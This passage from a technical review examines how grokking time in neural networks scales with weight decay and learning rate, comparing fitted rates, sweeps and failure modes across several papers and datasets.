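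Part of the difference is a factor of two. Multiplying the weights by (1 − ηλ) multiplies V by (1 − ηλ)², so weight decay alone shrinks V at a rate of about 2ηλ per step. Truong and colleagues compared their fitted rate for V, 1.41ηλ, with ηλ, which is the rate for the norm. The fitted rate is 0.70 times the correct baseline of 2ηλ, so in those runs too, V shrank about 30% more slowly under AdamW than it would from weight decay alone.

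The factor of two also appears in the paper's table of predicted delays. For p = 97, the table lists V_mem = 4,297, V_post = 307 and a theoretical time of 1,322 steps. The formula above the table divides ln(V_mem/V_post) by the fitted rate, which would give about 1,870 steps, whereas dividing by 2ηλ gives 1,320. The entries for the other six values of p match 2ηλ just as closely.

The rest of the difference comes from the shape of the fitted curve. The delay-law fit lets V approach a floor. The fit behind κ = 0.24 is a straight line through ln V with no floor, so it mixes the steep early fall with the later flattening. With a floor, the first-passage runs give values between 0.31 and 0.86, depending on the setting and the network. Adding the floor changes the MLP's value the most, from about 0.2 to 0.86.

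| Training | Curve fitted to V | Published rate | Rate divided by 2ηλ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batches of 512 | Exponential with a floor | 1.41ηλ | 0.70 |
| Full batch | Exponential with a floor | κ = 0.31 to 0.86 | 0.31 to 0.86 |
| Full batch | Exponential without a floor | κ = 0.24 | 0.24 |

The two papers agree when compared in the same units and with the same kind of curve. Both also argue that AdamW must shrink the norm at least as fast as weight decay alone, but every ratio in the table is below 1. Another result in the first-passage paper is also evidence against this claim. When Truong and colleagues switched off weight decay after memorisation, V grew, so AdamW's own steps were pushing the norm up.

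A third figure, the κ of 14 to 19 that *Weight Decay Regimes in Grokking Transformers* gives for its four-layer transformer, looks much further off. The unit of time is a more likely explanation than confusing the norm with its square, which changes the constant only by a factor of two, or ignoring the floor, which would make it smaller. That paper measures time in epochs, and one epoch in its set-up is nine or ten steps. Its grokking times were 1,090 epochs at λ = 0.1 and 83 at λ = 2. If ln(V_mem/V_post) is about 2, as in the delay-law sweep, dividing it by ηλ and by these times gives 18 and 12. With the times converted to steps, the results are about 2.0 and 1.3, close to the 1.41 of the delay-law paper.

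### Two learning-rate sweeps

If only the product ηλ mattered, grokking time at a fixed λ would be inversely proportional to the learning rate, so η times T_grok would be constant. The two papers by Truong and colleagues test this on addition mod 97 with λ = 1, with very different results. The batched runs trained on half of the pairs and the full-batch runs on 40%. The times are means for the batched runs and mostly medians for the full-batch runs.

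| η | T_grok, batches of 512 | η × T_grok | T_grok, full batch | η × T_grok |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.002 | 840 | 1.68 | 1,700 | 3.4 |
| 0.001 | 1,760 | 1.76 | About 3,000 | About 3.0 |
| 0.0005 | 5,280 | 2.64 | 7,000 | 3.5 |
| 0.0002 | 35,680 | 7.14 | Not tested | |
| 0.0001 | 100,350 | 10.04 | 35,600 | 3.6 |

In the full-batch runs, the product hardly changes, and the published exponent for η is 1.02 ± 0.08. In the batched runs, the product rises sixfold as η falls twentyfold, which is why the exponent given earlier is about 1.6. The true exponent may be slightly higher, because one of the five runs at η = 0.0001 did not grok within its training budget and the average excludes it. The batched runs follow the inverse rule at the high end, with an exponent of 1.07 between η = 0.002 and η = 0.001, but depart from it at lower learning rates.

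The delay-law paper attributes the rising product to the floor, but the floor should make the product fall as the learning rate decreases. V∞ is proportional to η, so a smaller learning rate lowers the floor and makes any fixed threshold easier to reach.

The paper also suggests that V_mem may depend on η, but this can't account for such a large change, because V_mem appears only inside a logarithm. At η = 0.001, ln(V_mem/V_post) was about 2.6. For the logarithm alone to explain the product at η = 0.0001, it would have to be nearly 15, which means V would have to fall by a factor of more than two million. The largest V_mem in the paper's weight-decay sweep was under 15,000.

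The theorem by Wang and Aitchison offers a partial explanation, since a smaller η has the same effect as a smaller λ combined with larger starting weights. The explanation fits the batched runs, where grokking time depends more steeply on η than on λ, but not the full-batch runs. Their exponents were 1.02 for η and 1.26 for λ, although the error on the λ exponent is large.

Batch size is the most obvious difference between the two sweeps. Small batches add noise to the gradient, and the effect of this noise depends on the learning rate, but it is hard to say whether it should speed up or slow down grokking. The batched runs grokked twice as fast as the full-batch runs at η = 0.002 but took nearly three times as long at η = 0.0001, even though they had more training data, which normally shortens grokking time. Neither paper varies the batch size while holding the rest fixed.

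Truong, Doan and colleagues found that grokking time changed sevenfold over a tenfold range of η at λ = 3, which gives a third exponent of about 0.85. The three exponents for η (0.85, 1.02 and 1.6) vary more than those for λ in most of the sweeps on modular arithmetic.

The delay-law paper also varied η and λ together, with three values of each and five seeds per combination. The results give little support to its claim that ηλ is the controlling quantity. If it were, T_grok times ηλ would be roughly constant, but the product averaged 9.58 with a standard deviation about 2.7 times the average. Much of this scatter probably comes from λ = 2, where the few runs that grokked in the paper's other sweep took over 40,000 steps. Those runs give a product of about 87, compared with 1.76 at λ = 1 and the same learning rate.

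### Why SGD fails at AdamW's settings

Both papers also tried stochastic gradient descent (SGD) without momentum, at η = 0.001 and λ = 1, and it never memorised the training data. In the first-passage experiments, its best training accuracy in 20,000 steps was 1.9%, barely above the 1% expected from guessing, while AdamW memorised and then grokked. In the delay-law experiments, all ten SGD runs failed to grok, and V fell almost to zero.

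SGD and AdamW apply the same decay here, but their gradient steps differ greatly in size. SGD can keep a weight at its current size only if the gradient on that weight is as large as λ times the weight. At memorisation in the first-passage runs, the gradient norm was about 0.05 and the weight norm was about 109, so with λ = 1 the decay would be about 2,000 times as strong as the gradient. AdamW avoids this imbalance because it scales its gradient steps up to about η, however small the gradient is.

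Gradient descent can grok when weight decay is small enough, so the delay-law paper goes too far in concluding that grokking requires an optimiser that can separate memorisation from the shrinking of the weights, as AdamW does. The same rough comparison suggests that SGD needs a λ of about 0.0005 or less. Manir and Rupa's MLP grokked with λ between 0.0001 and 0.001, and Kim's network with λ = 0.0003, both using gradient descent with momentum. The failure at λ = 1 mainly shows that a weight decay suited to AdamW can be thousands of times too strong for SGD.

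## Where does the relation fail at very low and very high weight decay?

At very low weight decay, most published failures to grok are runs that stopped too early. The inverse relation does fail there when something other than weight decay makes the network generalise, because the grokking time then stays finite as λ goes to zero. At very high weight decay, the network usually can't even fit its training data.

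### Runs that stopped too early

In the delay-law sweep, the runs that failed to grok at λ = 0.01 were stopped after 15,000 steps. Truong and colleagues assign both this setting and λ = 0.001 to a regime without grokking. The runs at λ = 0.001 had the same limit, but the inverse relation predicts a delay of about 1.2 million steps there.

Truong and colleagues instead attribute the failures to the lack of a gap in the norm to drive grokking, because the squared norm V was nearly the same at memorisation and at the end of the run. At λ = 0.01, however, V was falling, and the gap was small because the runs were short. V fell by 19%, from 14,686 to 11,877, when decay alone would have removed about 25% in the same time. On a log scale, that is 0.74 times the speed of decay alone, close to the 0.70 from the same group's runs at λ = 1.

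The result at λ = 0.001 is less clear. V rose slightly, from 14,808 to 15,060, although decay alone would have lowered it by about 3%. AdamW's gradient-based steps push the norm up, and at this λ they outweighed the decay. If that continued, the norm might never fall to the size at which these networks usually grok, and the wait would be longer than 1/λ predicts. Only a much longer run could show whether this happens.

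Manir and Rupa allowed 400,000 steps, which was too few for their weakest weight decay settings. Their transformer never grokked at λ = 0.01, where the inverse relation predicts a delay of about two million steps, based on the average delay at λ = 0.1. Their MLP memorised the data at λ = 0.00001 but did not grok, and the relation predicts 2.2 million steps for that setting.

### A boundary that moves with the budget

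*Weight Decay Regimes in Grokking Transformers* puts the boundary between memorising and grokking at λ_c = 0.0158, the weight decay at which half the runs grok. The estimate comes from 210 runs of a four-layer transformer at 13 values of λ.

The paper also derives how such a boundary depends on training time. Suppose the weight norm approaches its final value exponentially, at rate ηκλ per epoch, where κ is a measured correction for AdamW. After T epochs, a fraction e^(−ηκλT) of the fall is still to come. If a network groks once only 1% of the fall remains, the weakest decay that works is

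λ_c = ln(100) / (ηκT)

With η = 0.001, κ = 18.6 and T = 20,000 epochs, the predicted λ_c is 0.0124, which is inside the 95% confidence interval for the measured boundary (0.011 to 0.020). λ_c is inversely proportional to training time, so training for 200,000 epochs would lower it to about 0.0012.

The dependence on T is sound, but the numerical agreement is weak evidence for the formula because it relies on setting the remaining share of the fall at 1%. At 10%, λ_c would be 0.0062, and at 50% it would be 0.0019. The paper uses 1% to match its criterion of 99% test accuracy, but accuracy and the norm need not complete the same share of their change at the same time. At λ = 0.1 the networks grokked after 1,090 epochs, when, by the formula, 13% of the fall still remained. The correction κ also varied from 8.1 to 19.2 across five seeds, so the predicted boundary ranges from 0.012 to 0.028.

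The measured grokking times give a simpler estimate of the boundary. If 1,090 epochs are enough at λ = 0.1, the inverse relation gives a boundary of 109/T for a budget of T epochs, or 0.011 for 10,000 epochs. In the paper's comparison of four arithmetic operations, which used that budget, the boundary for the same small transformer was 0.0077 (interval 0.0056 to 0.0106). This is somewhat lower than 0.011 but much closer to it than to the 0.025 from the formula with κ.

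Another experiment in the paper is hard to reconcile with a fixed boundary at λ = 0.0158. It reset some of the network's attention heads (the parts that combine information from different input positions) to random weights. All ten control runs, in which no heads were reset, grokked at λ = 0.015, although about half should have failed if the boundary applied to them. A longer training budget would explain the difference.

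If the boundary depends on the training budget, a typical run there takes about as long as the budget to grok, and a longer budget would let it finish. This also conflicts with the paper's power law, in which the grokking time becomes infinite at λ_c.

#### Boundaries as a measure of speed

The same paper measured boundaries for other kinds of network on addition mod 97, each with 70 runs of up to 10,000 epochs:

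| Network | λ_c | Runs that grokked |
|---|---|---|
| Mamba (a state-space model, which reads its input in sequence) | 0.0144 | 46 of 70 |
| LSTM (an older recurrent network) | 0.0365 | 22 of 70 |
| MLP | 0.0511 | 13 of 70 |

Because all three networks had the same budget, these boundaries reflect how fast each one groks. If the inverse relation holds for each, the MLP takes about 3.5 times as long as the Mamba network at the same λ. The order of the boundaries doesn't show that an MLP needs strong weight decay to generalise.

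One result at the low end may be a real departure from the relation. In the experiment with four operations, 7 of 40 runs grokked within 10,000 epochs at λ = 0.003. The relation predicts about 36,000 epochs, scaling from 1,090 at λ = 0.1. But half of the 40 runs used a larger network with 19 million weights, and the boundaries for single operations in that network ranged from 0.003 to 0.025. Some combinations of network and operation may be faster, so the seven runs are weak evidence that something besides weight decay affected grokking time.

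### Generalisation without weight decay

If some other process would eventually make the network generalise on its own, it limits how long the wait can get. Suppose that weight decay alone would take C/λ steps, the other process alone would take T₀ steps, and their speeds add up. The wait is then

T = 1 / (λ/C + 1/T₀)

With invented values of C = 1,200 and T₀ = 1,000,000:

| λ | Inverse relation alone | With the other process |
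|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 12,000 | 11,900 |
| 0.01 | 120,000 | 107,000 |
| 0.001 | 1,200,000 | 545,000 |
| 0 | Never | 1,000,000 |

At low λ, the points on a log-log plot bend below the straight line and level off at T₀. If runs stop too early, there are no points in that region. Liu and colleagues' image classifiers, which generalised early at very low decay, fit the levelling-off pattern. For modular arithmetic, the best-known evidence of a finite T₀ is Power and colleagues' division run, which generalised after nearly a million steps of plain Adam.

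#### Slingshots

Thilak, Littwin and colleagues (2022), in *The Slingshot Mechanism*, trained networks with adaptive optimisers such as Adam and no weight decay. Late in training they saw a repeating cycle in which the training loss stayed tiny for a long time, then spiked while the norm of the last layer's weights grew quickly, and then training stabilised again. Without explicit regularisation, grokking happened almost exclusively at the start of these "slingshots".

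Adam makes such a cycle possible because its steps stay large even when the gradients are tiny. Near a sharply curved minimum, these steps can move the network away from its solution. A larger ε, the small constant in Adam's denominator, suppresses the effect by shrinking the steps when gradients are tiny.

The timing of slingshots depends on the optimiser's settings, which gives no reason to expect a wait proportional to 1/λ. It may also vary a lot between seeds. Manir and Rupa suggest that slingshots caused their transformer's delays at λ = 1 to range from 30,000 to 76,000 steps, though those runs did have weight decay.

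#### From lazy to rich training

Slingshots require an adaptive optimiser, but Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues (2024) obtained grokking with plain gradient descent and no weight decay in *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics*. They trained a two-layer network to reproduce a polynomial. The network first fitted the training data with almost unchanged features, as a kernel method would (lazy training). Later it learned features suited to the task (rich training), and the test loss fell.

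Kumar and colleagues controlled the delay by multiplying the network's outputs by a constant. When the constant is large, tiny changes to the weights can fit the data, so the features hardly change at first and the delay is long. The network has to learn features from the start if the constant is small. The delay also requires initial features that suit the task badly, and a training set large enough for the network to generalise eventually but not so large that training and test loss fall together.

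Lyu and colleagues describe a similar switch, but in their theorem weight decay causes it. In Kumar and colleagues' experiments, the remaining training loss keeps changing the features after the network has roughly fitted the data. Grokking time therefore depends on how fast the network learns features, and it can be finite even without weight decay (λ = 0). But the features have to improve before the training loss reaches zero, because plain gradient descent stops there.

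#### Rounding errors in the softmax

Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues (2025) explain in *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability* why many classifiers fail to grok without weight decay. A classifier usually turns its outputs into probabilities with the softmax function, which divides the exponential of each output by the sum of all the exponentials. The cross-entropy loss is the negative logarithm of the probability assigned to the correct answer.

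After memorisation, enlarging the weights still lowers the training loss, and Prieto and colleagues found that the gradient points largely in this direction. The correct output then grows until its exponential is far larger than the others. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, adding anything smaller than about 0.00000006 to 1 leaves 1, so the computer rounds the loss to exactly zero once the correct output leads the others by about 17. The example then contributes practically nothing to training. Prieto and colleagues call this "softmax collapse".

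Weight decay may matter partly because it keeps a network's outputs small enough for learning to continue. Two experiments tested this explanation. Replacing the exponential in the softmax with a function that grows more slowly let networks grok without any weight decay. Removing the part of each gradient that only rescales the weights made them generalise with little or no delay. If this explanation is right, a run at λ = 0 can stop learning permanently, and training it for more steps would not help.

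#### Runs that don't grok at λ = 0

In *The Geometry of Multi-Task Grokking*, transformers were trained on two or three operations at once with AdamW. Without weight decay, none of them generalised within budgets of 50,000 to 250,000 steps. All the runs with λ between 0.1 and 1 generalised. The paper concludes that weight decay is essential for grokking several tasks.

The training runs at λ = 0 were too short to rule out later generalisation. At λ = 0.1 the networks already needed about 98,000 steps for addition with two tasks and 180,000 with three, and Power and colleagues' division run took much longer than 250,000. The failures at λ = 0 show only that no other process led to generalisation within the training budget.

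The networks' weights kept changing, however. In the three-task runs without decay, a single direction accounted for about 70–80% of the movement of the attention weights, compared with 50–55% in the runs that grokked. This is consistent with the networks mostly enlarging their weights, as in softmax collapse, but doesn't prove it. Repeating the runs at λ = 0 with the modified softmax would test this directly. If they grokked, the original runs probably failed because of rounding errors rather than a lack of time.

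### Why strong decay stops learning

*Weight Decay Regimes in Grokking Transformers* has a simple argument for why the upper limit is different in kind. Suppose training minimises the loss plus λ times the size of the weights, and compare three solutions:

- a memorising one, with large weights and a low loss
- a generalising one, with smaller weights and an equally low loss
- a collapsed one, with weights near zero and the loss of a network that guesses

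The generalising solution beats the memorising one at any λ above zero, because it is smaller and fits equally well. In principle, then, there is no lower limit, only a longer wait. But the collapsed solution wins once λ exceeds

(ℓ_C − ℓ_G) / (ω_G − ω_C)

where ℓ is the loss and ω the size of the collapsed (C) and generalising (G) solutions. More training does not move this limit.

#### The trap near zero

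Real networks can fail well below that limit. Manir and Rupa's four-layer MLP, trained by gradient descent with momentum, had its shortest delay at λ = 0.001. At λ = 0.002, none of the three runs reached 99% training accuracy within 60,000 steps.

At λ = 0.002, training reached the collapsed solution even though a better one existed. A network of this kind that grokked had about 1.15 million weights with a root-mean-square size of 0.0225, so the sum of their squares, V, was about 580. If the decay was coupled, the penalty (λ/2)V would be about 0.6 at λ = 0.002, well below the loss of 4.6 from guessing among 97 answers.

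A likely reason is that small weights make it hard for a deep network to learn. The gradient for each weight depends on the product of the weights in the other layers. This MLP has six layers of weights, including the input and output layers, so if every weight halves, the gradient falls roughly 32-fold but the pull of weight decay only halves. Once the weights are small enough, decay outweighs the gradient and shrinks them to zero. This would also explain why doubling λ from its best setting caused complete failure.

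Manir and Rupa's results on depth fit this explanation better than the one they give. At λ = 0.002 and a lower learning rate of 0.01, a narrower MLP with two hidden layers memorised the data in all five runs and grokked in four. None of the five runs grokked with four hidden layers. Three did with eight, but that network also had residual connections, which carry signals past each layer, and normalisation, which restores their size. Manir and Rupa suggest the four-layer network was stuck in a memorising solution, but their table lists no memorisation time for any of the four-layer runs, and they say weight decay prevented memorisation in a later experiment with the same settings.

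The activation function also affected whether networks grokked near the upper limit. With four hidden layers at λ = 0.002, no run with GELU grokked, compared with two of five with ReLU and three of five with tanh. This matches how well each function passes on weak signals. GELU roughly halves small inputs, ReLU keeps only the positive ones, and tanh leaves them almost unchanged. Further below the limit, at λ = 0.0005, with a wider network and a higher learning rate, GELU grokked in every run and was 4.3 times as fast as ReLU.

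#### How much decay can a transformer take?

AdamW is less prone to this trap because its steps don't shrink with the gradient. But strong decay still limits it, since each weight is an average of recent updates divided by λ. A weight can't stay much larger than about 1/λ, and the network loses anything that its updates don't renew within about 1/(ηλ) steps. At η = 0.001 and λ = 10, the size limit is about 0.1 and the time limit is about 100 steps.

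The published upper limits for transformers on addition mod 97 differ a lot:

| Transformer | Highest λ at which most runs grokked | Above it |
|---|---|---|
| Truong and colleagues, one layer, width 128 | 1 | 3 of 10 grokked at λ = 2, none at λ = 5 |
| *Weight Decay Regimes in Grokking Transformers*, four layers, width 128 | 2 | Collapse at λ = 10 |
| Manir and Rupa, one layer, width 512 | 5 | Not tested |

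In the delay-law sweep, the three successful runs at λ = 2 took 43,667 steps on average, about 20 times as long as at λ = 1. The paper gives 50,000 steps as its usual maximum, so some of the seven failed runs may also have succeeded with more steps. The runs at λ = 0.01 had only 15,000 steps. Under that limit, runs at λ = 2 would probably have seemed just as unlikely to grok.

Truong and colleagues say that grokking fails at λ = 2 because V is about 600 both at memorisation and afterwards, leaving no gap between the two values. But their theory predicts no delay in that case, so the network should generalise as soon as it fits the data. A better explanation is that the network has difficulty fitting the data, especially at λ = 5, where the paper lists no norm at memorisation.

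The same group's first-passage transformer, which trained on full batches instead of batches of 512, grokked at λ = 2 after 1,400 steps. Noise from small batches may do more harm under strong decay, because each weight then averages over fewer updates. This noise can't be the whole explanation, since the four-layer transformer also used batches of 512 and grokked at λ = 2 within 83 epochs.

Width and normalisation may also help. A wider layer sums more terms, so each weight can be smaller, and the transformers in the last two rows normalise the signals entering each block. But a much larger transformer, with 12 layers and 85 million weights, had collapsed by epoch 3,000 at λ = 1, where the small one grokked reliably. Both used a learning rate of 0.001, which is rather high for the larger network, so weight decay may not be the only cause of the collapse.

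In Manir and Rupa's larger sample, the transformer still grokked at λ = 5, but no faster than at λ = 1. On multiplication, all five runs at λ = 5 grokked, after delays of 20,000 to 64,000 steps.

In a collapsed transformer, all the attention heads have the same pattern. When their weights are close to zero, the heads can't distinguish between inputs, so each one attends equally to everything.

#### Losing the solution again

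A network can also collapse after it has grokked. *Weight Decay Regimes in Grokking Transformers* followed 20 runs for 20,000 epochs, far beyond grokking. All five networks at λ = 0.1 still generalised at the end, as did four of five at 0.5, three of five at 1 and four of five at 2. In one run at λ = 1, test accuracy had dropped to 46%. Five runs per setting are too few to establish that stronger decay makes collapse more likely. T_grok doesn't reflect a later collapse, because it is the first time that test accuracy passes the threshold.

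### A map of 7,560 runs

*A Spectral Theory of Grokking* covers both very low and very high weight decay in a single grid of learning rates and weight decays. The network has one hidden layer of 256 neurons and no biases. It learns addition mod 23 from 368 of the 529 pairs, with coupled weight decay. All 7,560 runs start from the same weights, use the same data and last 24,000 steps.

The paper sorts them into four outcomes with a threshold of 90% accuracy:

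| Outcome | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Grokking | Training and test accuracy both end above 90% | η = 2.4, λ = 0.00012 |
| Memorisation | Only training accuracy ends above 90% | η = 0.87, λ = 0.000033 |
| Forgetting | Training accuracy passes 90% but ends below it | η = 1.4, λ = 0.0012 |
| No fitting | Training accuracy never passes 90% | η = 29, λ = 0.00019 |

The learning rates look enormous because the loss is an average over 8,464 numbers, which makes the gradients very small. The definition of grokking doesn't require a delay, so a network that learned the training and test pairs at the same time would also count.

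#### The lower edge

At weak decay, the edge between memorisation and grokking lies close to the curve

ηλ = 0.00011

Multiplying this value by 24,000 steps gives about 2.6, so a network groks in time if the run lasts at least 2.6/(ηλ) steps. The memorising example in the table ran for only 0.7/(ηλ) steps and would have needed about 91,000 steps to reach 2.6/(ηλ). Most of the memorisation region at weak decay therefore probably consists of runs that ended too early to grok.

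The edge is slightly steeper than the inverse relation implies. Its slope on logarithmic axes is −1.17 instead of −1, so when λ rises tenfold, the learning rate needed to grok in time falls about 15-fold. Because all points along the edge have about the same grokking time, the slope gives the ratio of the exponents for λ and η, not the exponent for λ alone.

The paper also plots the step at which test accuracy first reached 10% in the runs that grokked. These times were roughly proportional to 1/(ηλ), although the line in the plot is the theoretical prediction rather than a fit.

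#### The upper edge

Towards strong decay, the lower edge turns upwards from this curve, so grokking in time requires ever larger learning rates. The paper's fitted curve ends at λ = 0.0007. Beyond that value, according to the paper's theory, the network never generalises, however long it trains. Above about 0.00084, the network also loses its fit to the training data. In the forgetting example, training accuracy reached 94.8% and then fell to 20.4%. Separately, training is unstable at learning rates above about 19, even with weak decay. All these limits were fitted to the map, so the map doesn't independently confirm their positions.

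The range of λ that allows grokking depends on both the learning rate and the budget. Taking 0.0007 as the upper limit and the simple curve as the lower one gives:

| η | Range of λ with 24,000 steps | Range of λ with 240,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | None | 0.00011 to 0.0007 |
| 1 | 0.00011 to 0.0007 | 0.000011 to 0.0007 |
| 10 | 0.000011 to 0.0007 | 0.0000011 to 0.0007 |

The values in the last column are extrapolated from the map. The training budget can account for much of the narrowness of the "Goldilocks" range of weight decay that Manir and Rupa describe. Training ten times as long lowers the bottom of the range by a factor of ten and hardly changes the top.

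#### The same map for a transformer

A second map covers 1,890 runs of a one-block transformer on the same task, each lasting 60,000 steps. Its lower edge lies at ηλ = 0.000017, where 60,000 steps is about one unit of 1/(ηλ). In the runs that grokked, test accuracy first reached 80% after a median of 0.92 units. The transformer also fails at strong decay and at large learning rates. Each map uses only one seed, so neither shows how far its edges would shift with different starting weights.

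## What has been tested on images, text and other data besides?

Outside modular arithmetic, the inverse relation has had few direct tests. The clearest on natural data is the MNIST sweep by Liu and colleagues, where the relation held over a single order of magnitude in weight decay (λ). A brief search found no sweep on text or on CIFAR-10 (a standard set of 60,000 small colour photographs) that reports grokking time at several weight decays. Much wider sweeps on image classifiers agree with a 1/λ rule, but they measure the time to the best test accuracy instead of grokking time.

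### Time to the best test accuracy

Lewkowycz and Gur-Ari (2020), in *On the training dynamics of deep networks with L2 regularization*, found this rule two years before the grokking version. They trained image classifiers with the penalty (λ/2)‖θ‖² added to the loss, and counted the steps until test accuracy came within 0.5% of its maximum for the run. This took about c/λ steps, where c depends on the network, the data and the other settings. For SGD without momentum, it took about c′/(ηλ) steps, so the learning rate η has the same role as in the grokking formula.

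| Network | Data | λ | η |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, three hidden layers of 2,048 neurons | 512 MNIST images | 0.00001 to 100 | 0.0025 to 50 |
| Wide ResNet 28-10, a large image classifier | CIFAR-10 | 0.000016 to 0.016 | 0.0125 to 1.6 |
| Smaller convolutional network, with and without batch normalisation | CIFAR-10 | 0.00005 to 2 | 0.01 |

The product ηλ spanned six orders of magnitude. The networks would not train at larger values and would have taken too long to train at smaller ones. The time to reach 100% training accuracy barely depended on λ, as in Liu and colleagues' copying task.

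The constant c was roughly twice as large at low λ as at high λ, so the exponent is slightly above 1. The exponent is 1.10 if c doubles over three orders of magnitude in λ, and 1.05 if it doubles over six. Nearly all the runs used the same starting weights, so there is no error range for these numbers.

The experimental design may also favour the rule, because each run in the main sweeps lasted for a time proportional to 1/(ηλ), for example 2/(ηλ) epochs for the fully connected network. If test accuracy rose slowly until the end of every run, the time of best accuracy would automatically be roughly proportional to 1/(ηλ). This can't be the whole explanation, because in some runs accuracy peaked and then declined.

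In another experiment, which doesn't depend on finding the peak, they trained the Wide ResNet with momentum and a falling learning rate, either for 200 epochs at every λ or for 0.1/λ epochs. With 200 epochs, accuracy was best at one value of λ and worse below it, but with 0.1/λ epochs it stayed level down to the lowest λ they tried. Weak decay therefore needed more training time, and an amount proportional to 1/λ was enough.

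### Why this is not grokking time

Grokking time uses a fixed accuracy threshold, whereas Lewkowycz and Gur-Ari compare each run with its own best result. The two measures can depend on λ differently. Suppose a classifier reaches 93% test accuracy after 50 epochs whatever λ is, and its best accuracy, 95%, after 0.1/λ epochs. The time to its best accuracy is inversely proportional to λ, but the time to 90% doesn't depend on λ.

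Accuracy can also peak without any delay after memorisation. To measure c with little compute, Lewkowycz and Gur-Ari trained the Wide ResNet with a strong penalty, λ = 0.01, for two epochs. They found c = 0.0066 with time in epochs, so accuracy peaked after two-thirds of one pass through the data, or about 32 steps, before the network had seen all its training images. They used c to predict the best λ for training budgets of 50 to 2,000 epochs, and the predictions were all within a factor of ten of the tuned values. That is close enough to be useful in practice, but it tests the exponent only loosely.

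Their theory also explains a different event. It covers infinitely wide networks in which multiplying all the weights by a constant multiplies the outputs by the k-th power of that constant. Under gradient flow, the outputs f on the training data obey

df/dt = −e^(−2(k−1)λt)·Θ₀∇L − kλf

where Θ₀ is a fixed matrix that describes how training on one example changes the output for another, and ∇L is the gradient of the loss with respect to the outputs. The first term fits the data, but the exponential makes it fade. The second term shrinks the outputs towards zero. For k of 2 or more, the network learns and then loses what it has learned, at a time of order 1/λ. Performance peaks because decline sets in at that time, whereas in grokking the improvement itself arrives then.

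They also give a simpler argument, much like the one for flat directions in linear models, that training settles in a time of about 1/λ. They don't consider it sufficient, because in some of their networks accuracy peaks before training settles.

#### Two set-ups where the rule fails

A fully connected network with just 64 neurons per layer, trained on CIFAR-10, followed the inverse-proportional relation only when λ was above its best value. Below that value, the time to peak accuracy was constant and equal to the time without any penalty. A grokking sweep would level off in the same way if the network had a second route to generalisation, but here accuracy peaked before training accuracy reached 100%, so the network had not memorised the training set first.

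The other exception is ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, trained on the much larger ImageNet collection. Even with longer training, runs with a small λ did not perform as well as the others, although runs with the same ηλ performed similarly. Lewkowycz and Gur-Ari attribute both failures to networks that are too small for their data. Grokking experiments usually avoid this problem because they use small training sets that the network can memorise easily.

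### Delays on film reviews and molecules

Liu and colleagues also delayed generalization on text and on molecules by shrinking the training set and enlarging the starting weights. They did not vary λ systematically in either experiment.

The text experiment used IMDb, a collection of 50,000 film reviews labelled positive or negative. A two-layer LSTM learned to classify the reviews using only the 1,000 most frequent words. When trained on 1,000 reviews, with starting weights six times the standard size and weight decay λ = 1, the network fitted its training data within 100 steps, but test accuracy did not start to rise until around step 1,000. The rise was more gradual than on arithmetic or MNIST. With standard starting weights and no weight decay, the network generalised early. This comparison changes both the starting weights and the weight decay, so it can't isolate the effect of either.

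If the critical norm is about the standard one and the decay is decoupled, the formula gives ln(6)/(ηλ), or about 1,800 steps, at the learning rate used, 0.001. That is the right order of magnitude, but one value of λ can't test the exponent. A real test would take little compute. If the wait is about 1,000 steps at λ = 1, the relation predicts about 100,000 at λ = 0.01, which is an ordinary length for a grokking experiment.

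The molecular data came from QM9, a database of small molecules. A graph network, which passes information between bonded atoms, was trained to predict how easily an electric field distorts each molecule's electron cloud. With starting weights three times the standard size, the test loss dropped sharply at around 10,000 steps. This delay did not occur with standard starting weights. Both runs used zero weight decay.

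This result suggests what a sweep of λ on QM9 might look like. If the weights started three times too large, decoupled decay alone would take about 1,100/λ steps to shrink them to the right size at η = 0.001. That is less than 10,000 steps only if λ is above 0.11. At much weaker decay, whatever caused the drop at λ = 0 would take effect before decay did, and the curve of grokking time against λ would flatten.

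Liu and colleagues wrote in 2022 that they had not yet seen clear signs of grokking in large language models, so there was no clear delay to measure. They suggested that pre-training gives such models good representations in advance, and that the best representation of language may be much messier than that of arithmetic.

### MNIST with a rising weight norm

Golechha (2024), in *Progress Measures for Grokking on Real-world Tasks*, used the same MNIST and IMDb set-ups to study which quantities change when a network groks. The MNIST network started from weights eight times the standard size and trained for 100,000 steps at η = 0.001 and λ = 0.01. (The text gives the loss as cross-entropy, but the list of settings gives mean squared error.) For IMDb, Golechha copied the settings of Liu and colleagues exactly. Golechha did not vary λ in either experiment, so the results do not test the exponent.

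Later papers cite Golechha's result from a modified MNIST run. Golechha subtracted δ times the sum of squared weights from the loss, with δ = 2 × 10⁻¹⁰, which rewards large weights. The network still grokked while its weight norm kept rising. Truong and colleagues describe this as grokking without weight decay, but Golechha never mentions turning weight decay off.

The norm could have risen with weight decay still on. If the gradient of the loss is negligible after memorisation and Adam's ε has its usual value of 10⁻⁸, the gradient of the extra term is much smaller than ε. Adam then can't scale it up to a full step, and the term makes each weight grow by a fraction 2δη/ε = 0.04η per step, while weight decay shrinks it by only 0.01η. The network therefore has an effective weight decay of about −0.03, and T = C/λ has no meaning for negative λ.

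The delay on MNIST also depends on settings other than λ. In another of Golechha's runs, at the same λ, it disappeared completely with dropout, which switches off a random 30% of the neurons at each training step.

### Neural collapse

Neural collapse is a pattern that often appears late in a classifier's training. The outputs of the last hidden layer, called features, become almost identical for all training images of the same class, while the class averages spread out evenly.

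Sakamoto and Sato (2025), in *Explaining Grokking and Information Bottleneck through Neural Collapse Emergence*, argue that this process causes the late rise in test accuracy. If new images of a class also land close together, a classifier can separate them from other classes more easily. Sakamoto and Sato trained a four-layer network on MNIST with AdamW, η = 0.001 and starting weights eight times the standard size. At several values of λ, with five seeds each, test accuracy rose when the features collapsed, not when the network fitted its training data. With stronger decay, the collapse and the rise in accuracy came sooner, and the gap between memorisation and generalisation narrowed.

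Sakamoto and Sato's experiment is the closest thing to a recent λ sweep on natural data, but they show the results as training curves and fit no exponent. One run at λ = 0.01 had reached 88% test accuracy by step 100,000. The simple formula gives a grokking time of ln(8)/(ηλ), or about 208,000 steps, so this network generalized earlier than the formula predicts, as Liu and colleagues' MNIST networks did at weak decay.

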